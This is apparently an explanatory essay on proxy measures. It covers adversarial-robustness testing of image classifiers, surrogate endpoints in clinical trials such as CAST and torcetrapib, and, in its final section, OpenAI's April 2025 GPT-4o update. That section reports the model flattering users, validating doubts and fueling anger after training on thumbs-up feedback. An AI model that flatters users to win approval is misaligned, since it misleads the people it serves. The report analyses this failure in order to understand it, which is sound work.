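*AutoAttack* combines four attacks and needs no tuning. The leaderboard *RobustBench* (2020) uses it to compare defenses under the same conditions. Because AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, the leaderboard excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimization for each input. Croce and colleagues, who maintain RobustBench, argue that with these restrictions, a standard test is mostly accurate without adaptive attacks. They also accept adaptive results from outside researchers, so that the leaderboard can show the lowest known accuracy of each defense under attack.

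*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for RobustBench classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, under both AutoAttack and a single 100-step gradient attack. For eleven of them, robust accuracy was only 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points lower under AutoAttack, and the two attacks ranked them in nearly the same order. But for "ensemble everything everywhere", a defense that uses randomness, robust accuracy under AutoAttack and under an adaptive attack differed by about 50 points. A score from a standard attack can therefore be useful, but it means little if the defense obstructs that attack.

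Adversarial training is the main defense that has held up in re-tests. It works by including an optimizing attacker in the model's own training. In 2018, the adversarially trained model that Athalye and colleagues tested reached 47% accuracy under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard, and the most robust CIFAR-10 model reached 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255.

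| Dataset and allowed change | Models | Average accuracy on unaltered images | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

These robust models are less accurate on unaltered images. The best one for CIFAR-10 labels 93.6% of them correctly, while the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5%. Part of that gap comes from different network designs. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists this poor transfer to other threat models among the method's main weaknesses.

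Robust accuracy may never reach 100% under this threat model. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) predicts that accuracy will level off near 90% on CIFAR-10 as models and data grow. People in a small experiment also scored about 90% on the altered images, because roughly one in ten no longer matched its original label. A classifier that still gave those images their original labels would count as robust, even though people would consider the labels wrong.

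### Warning signs of a failed test

Several simple checks can expose a weak attack without requiring a better one. Most rely on the fact that the worst case in a set of options is at least as bad as the worst case in any subset of it. If measured results violate this, the attack on the larger set missed its worst case.

**Accuracy must fall to chance when large enough changes are allowed.** An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 can turn any image into the same solid gray. No classifier can do better than guessing on these images, which is 10% accuracy for ten equally common classes. The error-correcting defense still scored nearly 40% at this limit. Its developers took the decline in accuracy as evidence of real robustness, but Tramèr and colleagues recognized that accuracy should have fallen much further. Their attack reduced accuracy at the normal limit from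 57% to under 5%. Raising the limit must also never raise accuracy, because the attacker can still use the smaller change.

**More attack steps should not raise a defense's measured accuracy.** An attack with many steps can keep the best image it has found so far, so it should do at least as well as an attack with one step. If the one-step attack does better, the longer search is probably stuck. The attack should also run until accuracy stops falling, which Carlini and colleagues suggest checking by doubling the number of steps. In one evaluation, an ensemble of networks scored 48% after a ten-step attack. A longer run with larger steps lowered this to 10%, and further attempts with a second method lowered it to zero.

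**An evaluation is suspect if an attack with less information does better than one with more.** An attacker who knows the classifier's parameters can ignore them and use any method available to an outsider. Yet images designed to fool a different model reduced the accuracy of thermometer encoding to 67%, while an attack with full access reduced it only to 80%. Random guessing should also not find errors that a guided search misses. It is also suspicious if an adaptive attack does no better than one unaware of the defense, as happened in the original test of mixup inference.

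Another check tests the attack itself. The tester changes the classifier so that every image has a nearby version with a different label, then runs the original attack. Since such a version always exists, failing to find one means the attack is inadequate. The original attack on the "ensemble everything everywhere" defense passed this test only 60% of the time.

These checks all evaluate the attack, not the defense. Failing one proves that the reported robustness is unreliable, but the defense may still have some value, as ME-Net did. Passing them is weaker evidence that the reported robustness is reliable. The defense with separate detectors showed none of the usual signs of obstructed gradients, but its robust accuracy still fell by almost two thirds. Carlini and colleagues stress that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound evaluation.

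### Scoring each image by its strongest attack

Testers usually run several attacks, and there are two ways to combine the results. They can compute accuracy under each attack and report the lowest figure, or count an image as robust only if it withstands every attack. In symbols, with c(a, x) equal to 1 if the classifier labels image x correctly under attack a, these are

min over a of [ mean over x of c(a, x) ] and mean over x of [ min over a of c(a, x) ].

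Robust accuracy can be estimated as the lowest accuracy under any single attack, or as the share of images classified correctly under every attack. The second figure can never be larger than the first. It is also closer to the definition of robust accuracy, because a real attacker can choose a different method for each image. Suppose two attacks each fool the classifier on 30% of images, with no overlap. Accuracy is 70% under either attack, but only 40% of images withstand both.

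Combining attacks image by image often lowers the measured accuracy only slightly below the accuracy under the best single attack. Zhang and colleagues' two best attacks left accuracies of 11.3% and 13.8% on CIFAR-10, and combining them gave 10.9%. Combining attacks still prevents misleading comparisons in which one defense looks better under a weak attack and the other under a strong one. The resulting accuracy is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the strongest attack on an image may be one that nobody tried.

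### Certified robustness

A proof can provide a limit from the other side. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images for which a computation proves that no permitted change alters the correct label. It follows that

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any attack.

The computation is static and involves no learner, but its result holds for every attacker within the threat model, including those who invent new methods later.

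The most widely applicable approach is *randomized smoothing*. The classifier labels many copies of an image, each with fresh random noise, and the most common label wins. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and a noisy copy receives the winning label with probability p, which is more than one half. If an attacker moves the image by a straight-line (Euclidean) distance r, the cloud of noisy copies moves by r too, but the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case, the probability of the winning label drops to

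Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This stays above one half as long as

r < σ Φ⁻¹(p).

The argument does not depend on how the attacker chose the change or on the network's gradients, so a defense cannot pass by making such a change harder to find.

The guaranteed distance is often short. With color values between 0 and 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, it is 0.58. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it by 1.74, three times as far. Guaranteeing that distance at the same noise level would require all but about two in a trillion noisy copies to receive the winning label. More noise extends the guarantee but lowers accuracy. With σ = 1, 96% agreement would be enough, but the noise would be as large as the whole range from black to white, and most classifiers would struggle to recognize anything.

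Computation also limits the certified distance, because p must be estimated from a finite number of copies. Even if 1,000 copies all receive the same label, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 99.3%, which gives a distance of about 2.5σ. Doubling that distance would take more than 15 million copies per image. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that certified distances are typically smaller than changes people cannot see, and that the method requires substantial computation.

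The proof also covers only the threat model and the images tested. A guarantee about small changes to color values doesn't apply if someone rotates the picture or puts a sticker on a road sign. Carlini and colleagues add that certifying one set of images proves nothing about any other image. Certified accuracy on a test set can still be used to estimate the share of new images that will be certifiable, if they come from the same source. The system can also rerun the computation on each new image to check whether the guarantee holds for its answer.

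## Clinical trials and meta-analyses of surrogate endpoints

Testing a surrogate endpoint in closed-loop use requires a randomized trial, in which researchers assign the treatment at random and then track who falls ill or dies. These trials are slow and expensive, whereas security researchers can attack a published classifier again within days. Medicine has still run many such trials, and in some the treatment improved the surrogate but harmed the patients.

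### CAST: fewer extra heartbeats, more deaths

A heart attack often damages the heart's electrical system, and many survivors have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the main pumping chambers. In the 1980s, doctors had good reasons to suppress these beats. Maloney (1989) notes in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that survivors with many extra beats were more likely to die, regardless of how well their hearts pumped. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes a plausible mechanism, in which extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, where the heart quivers instead of pumping.

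Two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed extra heartbeats well. Their manufacturers estimated in April 1989 that more than 200,000 Americans were taking them. According to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, doctors prescribed drugs of this class to suppress extra beats although nobody had verified that this prevented sudden deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing arrhythmias in heart attack survivors saved lives. It began enrolling in 1987 and took patients who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms. Doctors first gave each patient one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) to find one that worked. According to the sponsor's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a patient could continue only if the extra beats fell by at least 80% and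 runs of rapid beats by at least 90%. The trial then randomly assigned these patients to the drug or a placebo, so everyone in the treatment group had already met the surrogate target.

The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) counted 56 deaths among 730 patients on encainide or flecainide and 22 among 725 on placebo, a relative risk of 2.5 (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped both drugs. The final analysis, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), covered an average of ten months:

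| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused about one additional death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the excess deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The treated and control groups did not differ in fainting, heart failure or repeat heart attacks, so a doctor watching for milder problems would have had little warning. The danger was not apparent in the manufacturers' earlier records on more than 3,000 patients either. When a patient dies some months after a heart attack, the heart attack is the obvious explanation, so a control group is needed to detect an excess of such deaths.

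The trial continued with moricizine alone, and the investigators stopped this part early too. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 without it.

*Preliminary report* concluded that patients like those in the trial should not take encainide or flecainide, and left open whether the result applied to other patients. Doctors have since applied it widely. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they went too far by avoiding flecainide in several other heart conditions without direct evidence of harm.

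### Fluoride and torcetrapib

Denser bones usually break less. *Clinical trial of fluoride therapy in postmenopausal osteoporotic women*, by Riggs, O'Fallon and colleagues, revisits a four-year trial in which 202 women with osteoporosis took either sodium fluoride or a placebo. Fluoride raised the median density of the lower spine by 35%. But the women on fluoride had 163 new spinal fractures, compared with 136 in the placebo group (a difference that could be due to chance), and 72 fractures elsewhere, compared with 24. Density fell by 4% in the shaft of the radius, a forearm bone made mostly of compact tissue, and the new bone in the spine may have been weaker than ordinary bone.

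Haguenauer, Welch and Shea (2000) pooled eleven trials with 1,429 participants in *Fluoride for the Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporotic Fractures*. After four years, spine density was 16% higher with fluoride, and the relative risk was 0.90 (0.71 to 1.14) for spinal fractures and 1.85 (1.36 to 2.50) for other fractures. Higher doses increased the other fractures without reducing the spinal ones, so a doctor who raised the dose to get a better density reading would have made the patient worse off.

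Torcetrapib raises HDL, the "good" cholesterol. In a trial of 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease, all took a statin (a standard cholesterol drug) and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL had risen by 72% in the torcetrapib group and LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, had fallen by 25%. But that group had higher rates of major cardiovascular events, with a *hazard ratio* (the event rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the control group) of 1.25 (1.09 to 1.44), and of death, with a hazard ratio of 1.58 (1.14 to 2.19). Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mmHg and disturbed potassium levels and levels of the hormone aldosterone. Those are off-target effects, but the investigators could not rule out that the intended effect on cholesterol also did harm.

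### Surrogates that held up

*Viral load*, the amount of HIV in a patient's blood, has been a very successful surrogate. Ayupova and colleagues call a fall in viral load a reliable predictor of slower progression to AIDS. In a 1997 trial, adding the drug indinavir to two older drugs cut the share of patients who developed AIDS or died from 11% to 6%, and also lowered viral load.

Blood pressure has worked as a surrogate endpoint for drugs that lower it in quite different ways. In pooled trials, each 5 mmHg reduction in systolic pressure lowered the rate of major cardiovascular events by about 10%. LDL cholesterol has worked as a surrogate endpoint for statins. In pooled trials with about 170,000 participants, each 1 mmol/L reduction lowered the rate of major vascular events by about 22% and deaths by about 10%.

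By these two rules, torcetrapib's 25% reduction in LDL should mean about 12% fewer events for a patient who starts at 2 mmol per liter. Its 5.4 mmHg rise in blood pressure should mean about 12% more, if a rise does as much harm as an equal fall does good. These effects should roughly cancel, even before counting any benefit from higher HDL. The trial instead found 25% more events, so most of the harm probably came through some route that neither surrogate measures.

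The successful surrogates seem to differ from the failed ones mainly in the number of causal routes to the clinical outcome. HIV causes AIDS, so a treatment that removes the virus removes the cause. Extra heartbeats are only one of many things that go wrong after a heart attack, and a drug that suppresses them can cause a fatal arrhythmia. Every off-target effect adds another route. Maloney reports that advertisements to doctors had played down the known tendency of encainide and flecainide to cause arrhythmias.

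A surrogate is also easier to trust when the drug class is familiar. Doctors trust LDL as a surrogate for statins because large statin trials have counted deaths. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025) notes that LDL seems less predictive for fibrates, another class of cholesterol drugs. No large trials counting deaths existed for torcetrapib's drug class.

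Six well-known cases can't prove a rule, and causal routes are easy to count once the result is known. In 1988, a cardiologist could have drawn a simple diagram in which extra heartbeats lead to fibrillation, which leads to death.

### Patients and treatments

*Trial Design for Cancer Immunotherapy* (Saad, Coart and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two correlations that can support a surrogate. An *individual-level association* means that patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes. A *trial-level association* means that treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate have a larger effect on the outcome.

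Suppose patients whose tumors shrink live 18 months on average and the others live 10, whatever treatment they get. A new drug raises the share of patients whose tumors shrink from 20% to 40%. If shrinkage itself prolongs life, the drug should add 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 months to average survival. If tumors shrink mainly in patients who were healthier to begin with, the drug may add nothing. The individual-level association between shrinkage and survival is equally strong in both cases. Confounding by initial health can produce the surrogate paradox. A trial-level analysis avoids this confounding by comparing whole randomized groups, which start out equally healthy on average.

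An outcome that predicts survival in individual patients can be a poor guide to a treatment's effect on survival. One such outcome is a *pathological complete response*, which means that the tissue surgeons remove after drug treatment contains no remaining cancer. In one lung cancer appraisal, patients with this response had about half the death rate of patients without it (hazard ratio 0.49). But Kemp and Prasad (2017), in *Surrogate endpoints in oncology*, cite an analysis of 12 trials in which a treatment's effect on the rate of complete responses explained only 24% of the variation in its effect on survival. The two figures come from different sets of trials, so the comparison is rough.

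### The two-stage model

A trial-level analysis treats each randomized trial as one data point. The simplest version plots the estimated effect on the outcome against the estimated effect on the surrogate and fits a line. This can mislead because both estimates come from the same patients. If chance puts slightly healthier people in the treatment group, both effects look better than they are, so the surrogate can appear to predict the outcome even across trials of drugs that have no effect.

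Papanikos, Thompson and colleagues (2020) set out the standard remedy, a model by Daniels and Hughes, in *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships*. The first stage describes the errors within each trial. The estimated effects Y₁ (surrogate) and Y₂ (outcome) scatter around the true effects μ₁ and μ₂ with known standard errors and a known correlation. The second stage describes how the true effects vary between trials:

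μ₂ given μ₁ ~ N(λ₀ + λ₁μ₁, ψ²).

A good surrogate should meet three conditions:

- The slope λ₁ differs from zero, so that larger effects on the surrogate go with different effects on the outcome.
- The intercept λ₀ is zero, so that a treatment with no effect on the surrogate has no effect on the outcome.
- The leftover variance ψ² is zero, so that the surrogate effect determines the outcome effect exactly.

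Papanikos and colleagues check the first two by seeing whether the 95% interval for each coefficient contains zero. With only a few trials, the interval for the intercept is wide and will usually include zero, so a surrogate can pass that check even if the true intercept is large enough to matter.

The usual summary is the *trial-level R²*, the share of the variation in true outcome effects that the surrogate effects explain. If V is the variance of the true surrogate effects across trials,

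R² = λ₁²V / (λ₁²V + ψ²).

As with the reward-model benchmarks, a narrow range lowers R², because V is small when all the drugs have similar effects on the surrogate.

### A worked regression

The six trials below are invented, and each is large enough that within-trial error hardly matters. Effects are reductions in the log hazard, so 0.20 corresponds to a hazard ratio of e^(−0.20), or about 0.82.

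| Trial | Effect on tumor progression (x) | Effect on death (y) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| E | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| F | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The best-fitting line is y = 0.5x. The squared deviations from the line add up to 0.0042 and those from the average of y to 0.0480, so R² = 1 − 0.0042/0.0480 = 0.91.

Suppose a seventh trial reports x = 0.30. The line predicts y = 0.15, with a 95% prediction interval from 0.05 to 0.25. This corresponds to a predicted hazard ratio for death of 0.86, with an interval from 0.78 to 0.95. If the trial had found x = 0.10, the interval for y would run from −0.05 to 0.15, so the drug might increase deaths.

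The *surrogate threshold effect* is the smallest effect on the surrogate for which the prediction interval excludes zero benefit. In this example it is x = 0.20, or a hazard ratio of 0.82 for progression. It combines the slope, the scatter and the amount of evidence in one number that a trial designer can use. With sixty trials and the same scatter around the same line, the threshold would fall to about 0.13, or a hazard ratio of 0.88. The new trial's estimate of x is also uncertain, so a cautious reader compares the lower end of its confidence interval with the threshold.

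Kemp and Prasad object that researchers may try many cutoffs until one happens to predict survival well. This criticism is fair for studies that search for a cutoff, but it doesn't apply when researchers calculate the threshold from a single line they specified in advance.

Six trials are also too few to estimate the correlation precisely. An R² of 0.91 corresponds to a correlation of 0.96, with a 95% interval of about 0.64 to 0.995. Kemp and Prasad report that Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which advises on the benefit of new drugs, considers a surrogate proven only if the lower end of this interval is at least 0.85. It considers a surrogate disproven if the upper end is 0.7 or less. The six invented trials would meet neither criterion.

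### Three levels of evidence

Agencies that decide whether a health system should pay for a treatment often use the *Ciani framework* to grade the evidence for a surrogate. Level 3, the weakest, is biological plausibility. Level 2 is an association between the surrogate and the final outcome across individual patients, and level 1 is an association between treatment effects on the two across randomized trials. Before CAST, there was level 3 and level 2 evidence for extra heartbeats as a surrogate, but no level 1 evidence.

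Taylor and colleagues present a surrogate with strong evidence at all three levels. The *glomerular filtration rate* (GFR) measures how fast the kidneys filter blood, and its slope over time shows how quickly they are failing. No patient reaches kidney failure without a decline in GFR. A meta-analysis of individual patient data from 66 trials compared treatment effects on the three-year slope with effects on a clinical endpoint. That endpoint most commonly combined dialysis or transplantation, a GFR below 15, and a doubling of the waste product creatinine in the blood. The trial-level R² was 0.97 (0.82 to 1.00). The intercept was close to zero, and the coefficient was −0.35 for each milliliter per minute per year. A treatment that slows the decline by 0.75 units thus lowers the hazard by 1 − e^(−0.35 × 0.75), or 23%.

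The trials covered several classes of drugs, so they provide better evidence about a new treatment than trials of a single class would. But the surrogate and the clinical endpoint agree partly because they share a measurement, since doctors commonly estimate GFR from creatinine. When the researchers removed the doubling of creatinine from the endpoint, R² fell to 0.92 and its interval widened to 0.56–0.99.

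The choice of time window mattered more. Many kidney drugs cause an immediate change in GFR that differs from their long-term effect. When the researchers used only the slope after this early phase, R² dropped from 0.97 to 0.55 on the original endpoint, though it was 0.87 on the stricter one. A conclusion about GFR slope as a surrogate therefore applies only to the exact way the slope was measured.

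### Cancer trials

Cancer researchers have studied trial-level associations extensively. They usually want to predict *overall survival*, the time until death. Two common surrogates are *response rate* (the share of patients whose tumors shrink by a set amount) and *progression-free survival* (the time until the tumor grows past a threshold or the patient dies).

| Surrogate and outcome | Trials | Trial-level R² | Source |
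|---|---|---|---|
| Disease-free and overall survival | 15 of colon cancer treatment after surgery | 0.90 | Kemp and Prasad |
| Response rate and progression-free survival | Checkpoint inhibitors against chemotherapy in lung cancer | 0.84 | Saad and colleagues |
| Response rate and progression-free survival | Checkpoint inhibitors in various cancers | 0.47 | Saad and colleagues |
| Complete response and overall survival | 12 international trials | 0.24 | Kemp and Prasad |
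| Progression-free and overall survival | 13 of immunotherapy | 0.13 | Saad and colleagues |
| Response rate and overall survival | 13 of immunotherapy | 0.13 | Saad and colleagues |

Surrogates tend to predict each other better than they predict survival. Saad and colleagues report that, for chemotherapy and targeted drugs, response rate and progression-free survival are often strongly associated with each other, but each is usually only weakly or moderately associated with overall survival. A systematic review that Kemp and Prasad cite found 65 pairings of a surrogate with survival, of which 34 had a correlation of 0.7 or less and only 15 had a correlation of 0.85 or more.

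Immunotherapy can be effective despite its low R² values. Checkpoint inhibitors, which release a brake on the immune system, have often lengthened survival without delaying progression. The surrogate then understates the benefit, so a company that selected drugs by progression-free survival would discard good ones. One explanation is that immune cells entering a tumor can make it swell before it shrinks. Researchers have written special criteria to allow for this, but temporary swelling is unlikely to be the main reason, because an analysis by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found an R² of 0.26 with the special criteria and 0.28 with the ordinary ones.

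R² can also be low because patients in the control group often receive the new drug once their cancer progresses, which narrows the difference in survival between the groups even if the drug works. A high R² may partly reflect the fact that death counts as an event in both progression-free and overall survival. Missing trials make both high and low values less reliable. Only 5 of the 36 validation studies in the review attempted an exhaustive search, and in those five, data could be extracted from only 352 of 684 relevant trials.

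Approved drugs provide a more direct test. Kemp and Prasad report that after a median of 4.4 years, 5 of 36 cancer drugs approved on a surrogate had improved overall survival in a randomized trial, 18 had failed to do so and 13 had no clear result. Bevacizumab for breast cancer, a typical failure, delayed progression by 5.9 months, but later trials found no gain in survival or quality of life and considerably more side effects. The FDA withdrew its approval for that use in 2011.

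### Transfer to a new class of drugs

A surrogate is most useful for a new kind of drug, but the evidence for it comes from trials of older ones. In advanced colorectal cancer, an early meta-analysis that included only modern chemotherapy found a strong association between treatment effects on progression-free survival and on overall survival. A later meta-analysis that also included targeted drugs, which act on particular molecules in the tumor, found a weaker association.

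Papanikos and colleagues describe the choices open to an analyst. Pooling all trials assumes that every class has the same line. Analyzing each class separately avoids that assumption but often leaves too few trials. Their first proposal is a compromise in which each class j has its own slope, drawn from a common distribution:

λ₁ⱼ ~ N(β₁, ξ₁²).

Here β₁ is the average slope and ξ₁ measures how much slopes differ between classes. Suppose the average is 0.5, ξ₁ is 0.2, and a class with few trials has an estimated slope of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.2. The model gives equal weight to the class's own data and the average, so its estimate is 0.3. That is sensible if the low slope arose by chance, but not if the class really works differently. Their second proposal therefore lets the model estimate an outlying slope without using the other classes, with a probability learned from the data.

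For a class with no outcome trials at all, there is nothing to learn from, and the only guide to its slope is the distribution across classes. This can make a surrogate threshold impossible. Keep the average slope of 0.5, an intercept of zero and the scatter from the worked regression, and treat all of these as known. A drug from a new class with effect x on the surrogate then has the 95% prediction interval

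0.5x ± 1.96 √(ξ₁²x² + ψ²).

With ξ₁ = 0, the interval excludes zero once x exceeds 0.13, and with ξ₁ = 0.2, once x exceeds 0.20. With ξ₁ = 0.3, no effect is large enough, because the uncertainty about the slope grows faster with x than the predicted benefit does. In general, a threshold exists only if the average slope is more than 1.96 times ξ₁. Without a threshold, even a very large improvement in the surrogate is not enough to confidently predict a benefit, and torcetrapib's 72% rise in HDL is a fair example.

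Estimating ξ₁ requires outcome trials in several drug classes, which few diseases have. Papanikos and colleagues test their models by leaving out one trial at a time and predicting its result from the rest. Leaving out a whole class at a time would be closer to the question a developer faces. The Ciani framework addresses the problem by not counting evidence from another disease, drug class or comparison treatment as level 1, which leaves the developer of a truly new drug with levels 2 and 3. Prentice's criteria face the same restriction.

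### What agencies ask for

For traditional approval, the FDA requires a surrogate known to predict benefit. For accelerated approval, which covers serious diseases without good treatments, the surrogate need only be "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, but the company must run further studies. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has a similar conditional authorization, which it renews each year until the evidence is complete. According to Taylor and colleagues, more than half of all approvals by the two agencies rest on surrogates, and the FDA publishes a list of over 100 surrogates that it may accept.

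Some confirmatory trials measure another surrogate instead of the outcome patients care about. For IgA nephropathy, a kidney disease, companies can get accelerated approval for a drug that reduces the protein albumin in urine, then confirm its benefit with GFR slope (the rate of change in kidney filtration), a better-tested surrogate. In contrast, Ayupova and colleagues report that Japan's 1991 guideline for cancer drugs allowed approval based on response rates, while the 2006 revision requires survival data for the major cancers.

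Agencies that decide on payment are stricter, at least in their written guidance. Taylor and colleagues studied agencies in six European countries and found that all preferred trials with real outcomes, but only the German and British agencies specified how a company should validate a surrogate. There is no agreed minimum for the trial-level association. IQWiG and the guidance for the European Union's joint assessments, which began in January 2025, classify a correlation of at least 0.85 (an R² of about 0.72) as high. In early 2025, agencies from several countries, including Britain, Canada and Australia, published joint advice on surrogates that also builds on the three levels.

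In practice, companies often submit much less. Wheaton and Bujkiewicz (2025), in *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment*, reviewed 47 cancer appraisals by Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) from February 2022 to May 2023. Surrogates played a part in 18 of them, with 37 surrogate endpoints in all:

| Evidence for the surrogate | Number out of 37 |
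|---|---|
| Randomized trials | 11 |
| Observational studies | 7 |
| Clinical opinion | 12 |
| None | 7 |

The documents gave an explicit measure of association in only 6 of the 37 cases, and three of those came from a single appraisal. They quantified the relationship between the surrogate and the final outcome in two. One of these shows how the method should work, because the drug's hazard ratio for cancer recurrence was 0.57, below the surrogate threshold effect of 0.77. NICE recommended 17 of the 18 treatments, two of them only through a special fund for cancer drugs. The count may slightly understate the evidence, since some appraisals cited papers that contain a correlation without repeating it, but this still left the committee without the figure to weigh.

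Two reporting guidelines from 2024 are meant to fix part of this problem. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies et al., 2024) covers trial plans and has nine modified checklist items. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies et al., 2024) covers finished trials and has nine modified items and two new ones. Nearly 200 specialists and patient representatives from 30 countries rated the proposed items. One item covers whether researchers told participants that the trial was using a surrogate. Manyara and colleagues could not find a published trial report that described this well enough to use as an example.

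The guidelines encourage researchers to record the real outcome as well, even in trials too small to give a conclusive result on it, because later meta-analyses can use the data. They deliberately do not specify which validation methods are good enough. A trial can therefore follow every item and still rely on a surrogate as poor as extra heartbeats, though readers will be able to see that it did.

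### What surrogates save and what they cost

Some useful trials would never happen without surrogates. Early kidney disease can take 10 to 20 years to reach kidney failure, so a trial that used dialysis as its endpoint would have to study patients whose kidneys are already badly damaged and who benefit less from treatment. During the AIDS epidemic, the FDA approved the first wave of antiviral drugs based on rising counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, because patients could not wait for full survival data.

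A trial with two equal groups, 80% power and the usual 5% significance level needs about 31.4/(log hazard ratio)² events. To detect a hazard ratio of 0.80 for death, it needs about 630 deaths. If the slope is 0.5, as in the worked regression, the same drug has a hazard ratio of 0.64 for progression, so 158 events are enough, and they happen sooner than the deaths would.

Companies don't always use surrogate endpoints to finish trials sooner. Kemp and Prasad compare two drugs for the same type of breast cancer. T-DM1 was tested in patients whose cancer had already resisted treatment, with overall survival as an endpoint. Pertuzumab was tested in newly treated patients, with a surrogate, progression-free survival, as an endpoint. Both trials took about three and a half years. Kemp and Prasad suspect that the maker used the surrogate to reach a larger market first. Their comparison covers only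 one pair of drugs, and patients may also benefit from getting an effective drug earlier in their illness.

The main drawback of relying on surrogate endpoints is that small, short trials can't detect rare harms. Suppose researchers had tested encainide and flecainide only for their effect on extra heartbeats, with 100 patients in each group for two months. At the death rates in CAST, they could have expected one or two deaths on the drugs and zero or one on placebo, and they would have reported a clear success.

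## Case reports from the training of deployed AI models

Much of what outsiders know about such failures in commercial AI training comes from laboratories' accounts of their own runs. Like medical case reports, these accounts each describe one event in detail and often lack a control group.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

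OpenAI trains its chatbots by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The signals' relative weights determine which answers training makes more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data.

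OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one model. Each of the April changes had looked beneficial by itself, but such changes can still fail in combination. Suppose, as an invented example, that a flattering answer earns 0.20 less total reward than a frank one, and each of three adjustments shrinks that gap by 0.08. Any one adjustment leaves the flattering answer 0.12 behind and any two leave it 0.04 behind, but all three together put it 0.04 ahead, so training starts to favor flattery.

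The finished model then went through the usual checks:

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about tone and style, but the testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy |
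| Evaluation of sycophancy | None in the release process, although OpenAI had research under way on related problems |

The A/B test is the most instructive failure because it was a closed-loop evaluation of a sort, run with real users after training. The metrics OpenAI lists for such tests are thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, but the clicks were also part of the new training reward. A model trained to get thumbs-ups should get more of them in a test whether or not its advice is good, so the test mostly measured the proxy score again on new conversations.

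OpenAI had to decide whether the experts' unease alone was enough reason to hold back the update. It launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call". The experts look perceptive in hindsight, but their unease in April was weak evidence if they often feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine. OpenAI does not report how often that happens.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt late that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

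OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the update had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) found that post "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer one of May 2, comparing it to a good report on a service outage.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat behavioral problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some models before release. In training, it promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction, which is probably a better proxy than a click, although a learner can optimize against it too.

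OpenAI observed good offline results, a favorable A/B test and bad behavior after release, but it inferred the cause. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Neither post gives the weights of the signals, the evaluation scores or the size of the A/B test. Neither describes a run without the thumbs signal, which would be the obvious test of this explanation. The explanation is still plausible, since people tend to reward agreement.

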